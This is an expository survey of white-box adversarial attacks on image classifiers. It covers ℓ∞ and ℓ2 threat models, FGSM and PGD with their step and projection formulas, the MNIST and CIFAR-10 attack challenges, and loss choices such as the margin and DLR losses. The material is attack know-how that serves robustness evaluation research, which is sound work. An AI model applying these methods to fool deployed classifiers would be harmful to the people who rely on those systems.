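# White-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and their use as robustness benchmarks

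## Norm-bounded perturbations and what a white-box attack measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters or weights, are set by training on labelled pictures. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) recounts that in 2013 Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's independently published the finding that they could use a network's own gradients to alter a correctly classified picture very slightly and make the network mislabel it. The altered picture, which usually looks the same as the original to a person, is called an adversarial example, and a method for finding one is called an attack.

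Researchers also use attacks to measure a classifier's robustness. They run an attack on every image in a test set and report the share that the classifier still labels correctly. The meaning of this share depends on which changes the attack may make and how well it searches among them.

### Logits, gradients and white-box access

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, one of the two data sets used in most of this research, holds colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 brings it into the range [0,1]. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, from these values and predicts the class with the highest logit.

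The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities using pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For three classes with logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. If the picture shows a cat, the margin (the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the others) is 5 − 3 = 2. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

An attacker uses gradients to decide which way to change each pixel value. During training, the computer calculates how the network's error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. The result is 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the margin would change if that value increased slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and researchers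 measure an attack's computation in such passes, or queries.

An attack of this kind is white-box because it needs the model's parameters. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Real attackers will often have only black-box access, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for assuming white-box access. Designers cannot count on keeping a defence's algorithm secret, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. A model that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with less, though the reverse does not hold. A defender may still keep something secret, as cryptographers do with their keys, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

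The white-box assumption also means that the defender must commit to a model before the attacker moves. Goodfellow notes that if the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins.

### Two measures of a small change

A threat model states what the attacker knows, which changes the attacker may make to the image, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. Most benchmarks count any wrong label as a success, while a targeted attack tries to make the classifier predict one chosen wrong class.

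Write the change to the picture as δ, a list with one entry per pixel value. Two measures of its size dominate the field:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖2 = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

The attacker may add any perturbation whose norm does not exceed a budget ε. The images within this budget form a ball around the original, which is round in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image as a point within distance ε of it that has all its values in [0,1] and receives a different label. Goodfellow prefers a broader definition that includes any input designed to cause a mistake, but the benchmarks use the narrower one.

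The usual budgets come from convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, took its CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 from the earlier literature. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same budgets and adds 3.0 in ℓ2 for ImageNet.

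| Data set | Values per picture | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ2 length of a corner of the ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | about 1.74 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3.0 | about 6.09 |

The last column shows how different the two balls are. At a corner of the CIFAR-10 cube, every value has moved by the full 8/255, so the ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Within that ℓ2 limit, an attacker could move only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255. The attacker could instead move a single value by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit permits. Neither ball contains the other, so a classifier's result in one norm does not determine its result in the other.

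The valid pixel range [0,1] cuts off any part of either ball that lies outside it, so a white pixel, for example, cannot be made brighter. This does not protect the classifier, because every value can still move by 8/255 in at least one direction, and the attacker can therefore always reach at least one corner of the ℓ∞ cube.

### A classifier with an exact answer

For one kind of classifier anyone can compute the smallest harmful change with a pencil. Take two classes and a linear score w·x + b, where x is the picture, w a list of weights and b a constant, and let the sign of the score decide the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, build their attack on this case. If limits on the pixel range do not interfere, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

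- |w·x + b| / ‖w‖2 in the ℓ2 norm;
- |w·x + b| / ‖w‖1 in the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights.

The second formula follows from finding the largest change in score that an ℓ∞ limit allows. Each value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker changes every value by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. This changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the maximum possible. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the values together, and the best attack changes each value in proportion to its weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the general rule for all such norms, which is to divide the score by the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is ‖w‖2 for ℓ2 and ‖w‖1 for ℓ∞.

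Let w = (3, 4) and let the score be 1. Then ‖w‖2 = 5, and the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2. The change (−0.12, −0.16) has this length and lowers the score by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, to zero. In ℓ∞ the distance is 1/7, about 0.143, and the change is (−0.143, −0.143). Each change is slightly larger than necessary in the other norm, since the first has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.16 and the second an ℓ2 norm of 0.202. Both reach the boundary exactly, so a practical attack goes slightly further to cross it.

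A small ℓ∞ perturbation can change a linear score a lot when an image has thousands of pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if the score has n weights of average size m, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift it by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If all the weights have size m and every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is only about 1.7m. Goodfellow et al. tried the exact attack on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

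Deep networks have no such formula. The gradient at an image describes the network only near that image, and the decision boundary may curve farther away. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact share of images that stay correctly classified under every permitted perturbation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so an exact answer is out of reach in practice for large models. An attack instead searches for a permitted perturbation that causes a misclassification.

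### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

For an image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier already gets x wrong. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises as ε grows.

Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest perturbations that make the classifier mislabel them have ℓ2 norms of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The classifier's ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.9.

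Two families of attack estimate these figures. A fixed-budget attack looks for any error inside a ball of given radius ε. Run at 0.5 on the five pictures, it can give only the 40% figure. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so it estimates d(x) itself, and sorting the resulting distances gives the whole curve. Carlini and colleagues explain that drawing the curve with a fixed-budget attack requires repeating the attack at each budget or running a binary search for every picture. Benchmarks have nonetheless mostly reported one budget per norm and data set, which affects rankings.

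Part of the curve of accuracy against budget is known before any attack runs. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label better than chance. If a model scores well above chance at this budget, the attack has failed.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Anyone can verify a successful attack by measuring the size of the change and running the altered image through the classifier once to confirm that the label is wrong. A failed attack doesn't show whether the norm ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed one.

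The errors of an attack therefore all point one way. If a minimum-norm attack returns 0.7 for the third of the five pictures, where the truth is 0.4, the measured robust accuracy at 0.5 rises from 40% to 60%. No mistake in the search can lower the figure below the truth. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and how close the two lie depends on the attack. (Certification methods supply a lower bound, often a loose one.)

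So when two attacks are run on the same model, images and budget, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value, whatever its method. Results from several attacks can be combined by counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Comparing two models is less reliable, because the one that appears more robust may only be the one on which the attack worked badly.

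Results from an attack can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares a new attack with projected gradient descent, then the standard method, on a classifier of handwritten digits. The new attack lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy by more than 22 percentage points, which showed that the older result had overstated the classifier's robustness.

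Random trials cannot replace a deliberate search for failures, which is what an adversary carries out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### The case for norm balls and the case against

According to Goodfellow, the limits exist to keep changes small enough that the original picture's label still applies, rather than to make them invisible. Scoring a classifier's answer on a new picture requires the right label, and having people label every picture an attack produces is slow and expensive. On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without altering what the picture shows, so that the test includes as many altered pictures as possible.

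Goodfellow also prefers ℓ∞ to ℓ2 on these grounds, citing evidence from handwritten digits. Noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 looking like a 4, but its ℓ2 norm is 4.8. A particular 4 and a particular 9 are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, so an ℓ2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would also include a change of digit. In ℓ∞, the noise is smaller than any change of digit, with a norm of 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

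Norm bounds also make claims precise. Others can refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and two laboratories that use the same ball can compare results. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that adversarial research on language models lacks this precision. A chatbot has no single task to get wrong, and researchers must settle what counts as a harmful answer before they can count successes.

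Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the fullest case that norms are a poor stand-in for human sight. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most pictures it is a large change in any of these norms. Two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look altered to very different degrees. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that the standard ℓ∞ change of 8/255 was visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. It also measured these changes with LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference on which identical pictures score zero. The attacked pictures averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for light JPEG compression.

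A more damaging problem for the benchmark is that an attacked picture may no longer fit its label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. People also misclassified many of the attacked pictures that this model got wrong. Perturbations within the norm limit are assumed to preserve the label, but that is doubtful for those pictures. A perfect score is therefore probably not a sensible target, and differences between the top models may partly reflect pictures with no clear answer.

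For the second half of the objection, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video heavily because their viewers don't mind. Spammers create their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* makes the related point that attackers in practice rarely control every pixel, but may be free to alter one part of a scene conspicuously, for instance with a printed patch.

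Defenders of the norm ball concede most of this, but reply that the test is necessary, though not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited, and hold that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This follows logically if the attacker can make any small change as well as many larger ones. But an attacker who controls only a patch of the image cannot make most of the changes in the ball, so in that case the claim rests on experience. Passing the test also does not show that a model is safe in general. Goodfellow reports that a digit classifier regarded as highly robust in the ℓ∞ ball broke when attackers switched to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

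Resisting perturbations within a norm ball is still difficult enough to serve as a minimum test. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to these small, exactly specified changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

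## Projected gradient descent as the first standard attack

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst ℓ∞ change exactly. The first standard attacks on deep networks apply the same rule to the gradient, which plays the role of the weights near the image. They usually aim to increase the loss that training minimizes, rather than targeting the margin directly. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. For the cat picture, p is 0.876, so the loss is about 0.13, and it grows as p falls.

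### From one gradient step to many

Let L(x) be the loss at image x and g its gradient there. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly L(x) + g·δ. This approximation is linear in δ, so the sign rule gives the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a deep network it is only an approximation, but often an effective one. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made one deep network mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

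The approximation becomes inaccurate when the loss curves inside the ball. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues addressed this with the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping each pixel value after each one. They described it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), a paper mainly about photographing adversarial images with a phone camera, which found that many still work. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the clipped value as min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}, where x is the original value and x′ is the value before clipping. With ε = 8, a value that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255.

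Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the search as a standard problem of constrained optimisation, which is to maximise the loss over all permitted images. The textbook method for such problems is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the attack took over the name even though it climbs. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the ball around the original image.
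2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the new point lies outside the permitted set, move it back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat the gradient, step and projection for a fixed number of steps.

The random start is the main difference from BIM. It allows restarts from different points, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

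Mądry and colleagues showed how much the extra steps matter by testing three versions of one CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They trained one version on ordinary images and used adversarial training for the other two, which learned from adversarial examples generated during training, with FGSM for one and PGD for the other.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Small random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
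|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A benchmark that used only FGSM would have put the FGSM-trained network far ahead of the others, although seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The network had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, and it even classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones.

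### The step and the projection in each norm

The direction that raises the loss fastest depends on how one measures the length of a step. The attacker wants the step s that maximises g·s among all steps of norm α:

- in ℓ∞, s = α · sign(g), which raises the linear approximation by α‖g‖1;
- in ℓ2, s = α · g / ‖g‖2, which raises it by α‖g‖2.

For a gradient of (3, −4) and a step size of 0.01, the ℓ∞ step is (0.01, −0.01), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.07. The gradient has ℓ2 length 5, so the ℓ2 step is (0.006, −0.008), and the predicted rise is 0.018 + 0.032 = 0.05.

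The projection also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, the attacker clips each entry of the total change δ to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 0.02, a change of (0.025, −0.012) becomes (0.02, −0.012). In ℓ2, if δ is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies all of it by ε/‖δ‖₂. With the same ε, a change of (0.018, −0.024), which has length 0.03, becomes (0.012, −0.016).

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a second clip gives the exact projection, because both constraints apply to each value separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, this clip can only shorten the change, so the image stays in the ball, but the result may not be the nearest point that satisfies both constraints.

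### The argument that PGD stands for all gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues needed more than a good attack. They wanted to find model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over images x, of [ max over permitted δ of L(x + δ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is adversarial training. If PGD really finds the inner maximum, a network with a low loss under PGD has a low loss under every permitted change. But the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the ball, and a gradient method can stop at any of them. Their case for trusting PGD regardless has five parts:

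1. From random starting points, the loss rises steadily and levels off after a small number of steps.
2. It levels off at nearly the same height each time. For five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball until the loss stopped rising. The final values clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.
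3. The runs end in different places. The end points are about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dips along the line between any two of them. So the runs have sampled many peaks, and the agreement in height does not come from climbing the same one repeatedly.
4. Any other attack that relies on gradients has the same local information about the same surface, so it should not find much higher peaks.
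5. Nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses such first-order methods, which work from gradients and no higher derivatives. Practical attackers will therefore use them too.

Madry et al. conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks. They conceded that the loss might have isolated, much higher peaks, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

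The experiment supports the first three points well for the networks tested, but it is weaker evidence about other attacks. Suppose the loss has a higher peak that a run reaches from only one starting point in a million. There would be about a 90% chance that all 100,000 random restarts missed it, and their losses would still agree closely. An attack that chose its starting points or directions differently might reach that peak often, while still using only gradients.

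Runs with similar losses can also have different outcomes. Suppose two runs both end with the true class at a probability of 0.4, a loss of about 0.92. The model is still right if the remaining probability is split evenly between two other classes, but wrong if a single class holds all of it. For this reason or a related one, starting points mattered in Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST results. The model's accuracy was 91.8% against one run of 100-step PGD and 89.3% against 20 runs.

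The fourth point also depends on every attacker using the same loss surface, but an attacker can change the surface by choosing another loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The best single loss left 46.62% robust accuracy, and switching among all three within a run left 44.50%. One weakness of cross-entropy is that its gradient can almost vanish when a model is very confident.

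### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

To test the conjecture, Mądry's group invited other researchers in mid-2017 to attack two of its adversarially trained networks, under the rules in *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Entrants could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. They submitted a file with altered versions of all 10,000 test images. The group checked that every change was within the limit, ran the images through the network and published its accuracy.

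The group kept the weights secret at first, so the early entries were black-box attacks. It had published a digital fingerprint of each model file in advance, which let anyone confirm later that it had not swapped the model. It released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and opened white-box rankings for both.

| Attack | MNIST model | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
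| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted, 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |

*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) introduced the first attack in this table to beat PGD with restarts. Unlike ordinary PGD, which treats each image separately, it perturbs a batch of images together, so that each image's step also depends on the gradients of the others and on a term that pushes the images apart. It uses only first-order information, and a single run reduced the public MNIST model's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD.

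*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately against each wrong class, trying to raise that class's logit above the true class's. On the CIFAR-10 models, Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts. On the model that Mądry's group had trained, one MultiTargeted run per class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. The ordinary runs had given consistent results while missing adversarial examples that another gradient attack could find, a possibility that the 100,000-restart experiment could not exclude.

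Later MNIST entries lowered the network's accuracy further. Yusuke Tashiro's entry of February 2020 lowered it to 88.13% by spreading out the starting points. According to *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), the tuned attack used 50 steps per run to diversify the network's outputs, then 950 steps of PGD. The best entry, Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack, reached 88.00% in August 2021. The organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022.

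Attacks that query the network without using gradients also did well on this model, although Mądry and colleagues had expected robustness to be even greater against them than against white-box attacks. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports a query-only attack that reduced accuracy to 91.47%, lower than a single 100-step run of white-box PGD did. In January 2020, the Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced it to 88.25%, slightly lower than MultiTargeted did.

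The conjecture was therefore false in general, but only slightly wrong for these two networks. The best entries listed here reduced accuracy by 1.62 percentage points more than PGD with restarts on MNIST, and by 1.18 points more on CIFAR-10. Restarts accounted for most of the drop in accuracy between a single run of PGD and the best entries. Nobody reduced either network's accuracy to near zero, as PGD had done with the FGSM-trained network.

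### What a ranking on one model shows

The best entry, Yi's, shows that the MNIST network's true robust accuracy is at most 88.00%. A lower figure means a stronger attack, but the margins could be tiny. The next entry reached 88.04%, a difference of four images out of 10,000.

Which attack is stronger may depend on the model. Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient evaluations and tuned ordinary PGD carefully. Ordinary PGD reduced the MNIST network's accuracy slightly further, to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted was stronger on the CIFAR-10 network, leaving 44.05% accuracy compared with 44.51% for PGD. Gowal and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two networks' outputs behave near test images. The CIFAR-10 network is almost linear there, which suits an attack on one class at a time, while the MNIST network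 is not, so more restarts work better.

Mądry and colleagues also found that the first layer of the MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three scaled the image and set values below a threshold to zero. If a pixel stays below the threshold, changing it has no effect on the output, and its gradient is zero. Thresholding works on MNIST because the digits are nearly pure black and white, but it is not a typical defence for colour photographs, so an attack that does well against this network may have solved a problem that few other models present.

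Entrants to the challenges submitted finished images, and the rules set no limit on computation. Gowal and colleagues used up to 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps per image, or 1.8 million gradient evaluations, to reach 88.21% with ordinary PGD. The organisers' own entry used 50 restarts and 5,000 gradient evaluations per image. A ranking by final accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an attack did well by searching better or just longer, or how many errors all the entrants missed.

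### Why two PGD figures may not be comparable

Papers usually label a PGD attack by its number of steps, so PGD-20 takes 20 steps. The label leaves out the step size, the number of restarts, the loss and the rule for turning a gradient into a step. Some papers write 100×50 to mean 100 steps and 50 restarts, which is clearer but still omits the other settings.

Step size limits how far an attack can move in a given number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which is ε/4. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly used 0.15ε with 20 steps of BIM, and Gowal and colleagues describe about ε/10 as typical. Seven steps of ε/10 cannot move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the ball, but four steps of ε/4 can. A fixed step size can also make the attack repeatedly overshoot a maximum of the loss late in a run.

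PGD attacks with the same number of steps and restarts can still give different accuracies. On the MNIST challenge model, the organisers' PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts left 89.62% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used the same steps and restarts but tuned the other settings, and got 89.03%, which is 59 fewer digits classified correctly. The gap was larger on a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The TRADES leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under a single attack of 1,000 steps. The tuned attack by Gowal and colleagues left 54.05% with 20 restarts of 50 steps, which is the same number of gradient evaluations.

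Extra steps also affect some models much more than others. *ME-Net* (2019) presents a defence that reconstructs images before classifying them, and compares it with a network trained by Mądry's method. Under seven steps, the Mądry-trained network kept 47.2% accuracy and one version of the defence kept 67.3%. Under 1,000 steps, with the attack adapted to the reconstruction stage, the figures were 45.0% and 51.9%, so the defence's lead fell from about 20 points to about 7. Comparing its seven-step result with another paper's 1,000-step result would greatly overstate the defence's strength.

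PGD is no longer the strongest standard test, but papers still use it. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, call it the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness and test their models with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older optimisation method. Others report PGD alongside AutoAttack, under which many earlier PGD figures have proved too high. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and report both. With the module, the network's accuracy was 58.66% under PGD-20, 57.01% under PGD-100 and 47.28% under AutoAttack. Without it, the figures were 49.12%, 47.51% and 44.28%. The module thus appears to add 9.5 percentage points under both PGD-20 and PGD-100, but 3.0 under AutoAttack.

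## The loss an attack maximises

An attack succeeds when the classifier's label is wrong, but a gradient method cannot search for a wrong label directly. If the attacker scored each altered image 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, nearly every tiny change to the pixels would leave the score unchanged, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere. The attacker instead maximises a surrogate loss, a function of the logits that changes smoothly and should rise as the image gets closer to being misclassified. PGD usually uses cross-entropy. Croce and Hein identify this loss and PGD's fixed step size as reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness.

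### What each loss rewards

Write z_y and p_y for the logit and probability of the true class, and z_max and p_max for those of the highest-scoring wrong class, the runner-up. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Cross-entropy and its gradient are

- CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- ∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes.

Each step therefore lowers the true class's logit and raises every other class's logit in proportion to that other class's probability. The loss increases as the true class's probability falls, but a low probability for the true class doesn't always mean a wrong label. A confident model's small gradient is not a problem in itself, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs or direction, but a computer can round a very small gradient to exactly zero.

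In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a more direct loss as part of an attack that searches for small perturbations. The loss is the negative of the margin, z_max − z_y, where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_max is the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Its gradient, ∇z_max − ∇z_y, does not shrink as the classifier's confidence rises, and it depends only on the true class and the highest-scoring other class.

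The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes no label, but it multiplies the loss by 1,000. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits. If s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ are the four highest logits in descending order, then

- DLR = (z_max − z_y) / (s₁ − s₃)
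- targeted DLR, for a chosen wrong class t, = (z_t − z_y) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2).

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier's prediction is correct. The targeted form needs its own denominator because, if the target class t had the third-largest logit, the original denominator would make the loss always equal −1, leaving no gradient.

Suppose a four-class classifier gives an image logits of 12, 4, 2 and 0, where the first class is correct. Multiplying the classifier's logits by 15 gives a second classifier that assigns each image the same label as the original does.

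| Loss | Logits (12, 4, 2, 0) | Logits (180, 60, 30, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.00039 | 0, with zero gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Margin loss | −8 | −120 |
| DLR | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Targeted DLR, towards the third class | −0.91 | −0.91 |

In the first classifier, the true class has a probability of 0.9996, and the cross-entropy gradient is tiny but usable. In the second, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The true class then has a probability of exactly 1, the gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

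DLR avoids this, but its gradient can put more weight on lowering the third-highest logit than on lowering the true class's. For logits of 12, 4, 2 and 0, numbered in that order with the true class first, the gradient is 0.1∇z₂ − 0.08∇z₃ − 0.02∇z₁, so the weight on lowering z₃ is four times the weight on lowering z₁. As z₂ approaches z₁, the weight on z₃ shrinks towards zero and the DLR gradient approaches the direction of the margin loss gradient.

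### How much the choice matters

Croce and Hein found the problem from the worked example in a real model, a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits made PGD effective without changing any of the model's decisions. On the full test set, PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 78.94%, while the same attack with the margin loss reduced it to about 40%.

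In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculated that cross-entropy's gradient becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds about 103. The threshold is about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit. The gaps reach the thousands in Atzmon and colleagues' model but stay below 10 in the TRADES model.

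Croce and Hein then compared the three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using APGD, their version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. A few models account for much of the difference. One network with an ordinary accuracy of 93.52% had a robust accuracy of 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR, which adds about two points to the gap between the averages for those two losses. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, where it reduced accuracy to 44.56%, compared with 46.03% for DLR.

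The argument for DLR over the margin loss is that its worst failures are smaller. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size, their averages were almost identical (50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR), so DLR's lead on average depends on the search method used with it.

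Cross-entropy remains useful against classifiers with a random component. It left lower accuracy than DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such models. They suggest that lowering the model's confidence helps when an image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run. AutoAttack uses both cross-entropy and targeted DLR, so both are still used regularly, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

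In ℓ2, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference on the six models Croce and Hein tested. Yu and Xu's results on seven ℓ2 models agree, with at most 1.2 points between the best and worst of four losses. The models may explain these small differences more than the norm does. Underflow depends on the logits, so it would stop an ℓ2 attack just as completely as an ℓ∞ one, but neither set of models included a network like Atzmon and colleagues'.

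### Imbalanced gradients and margin decomposition

The margin loss can misdirect an attack even when its gradient is computed without numerical error. The gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens when the terms conflict and the larger one points the wrong way.

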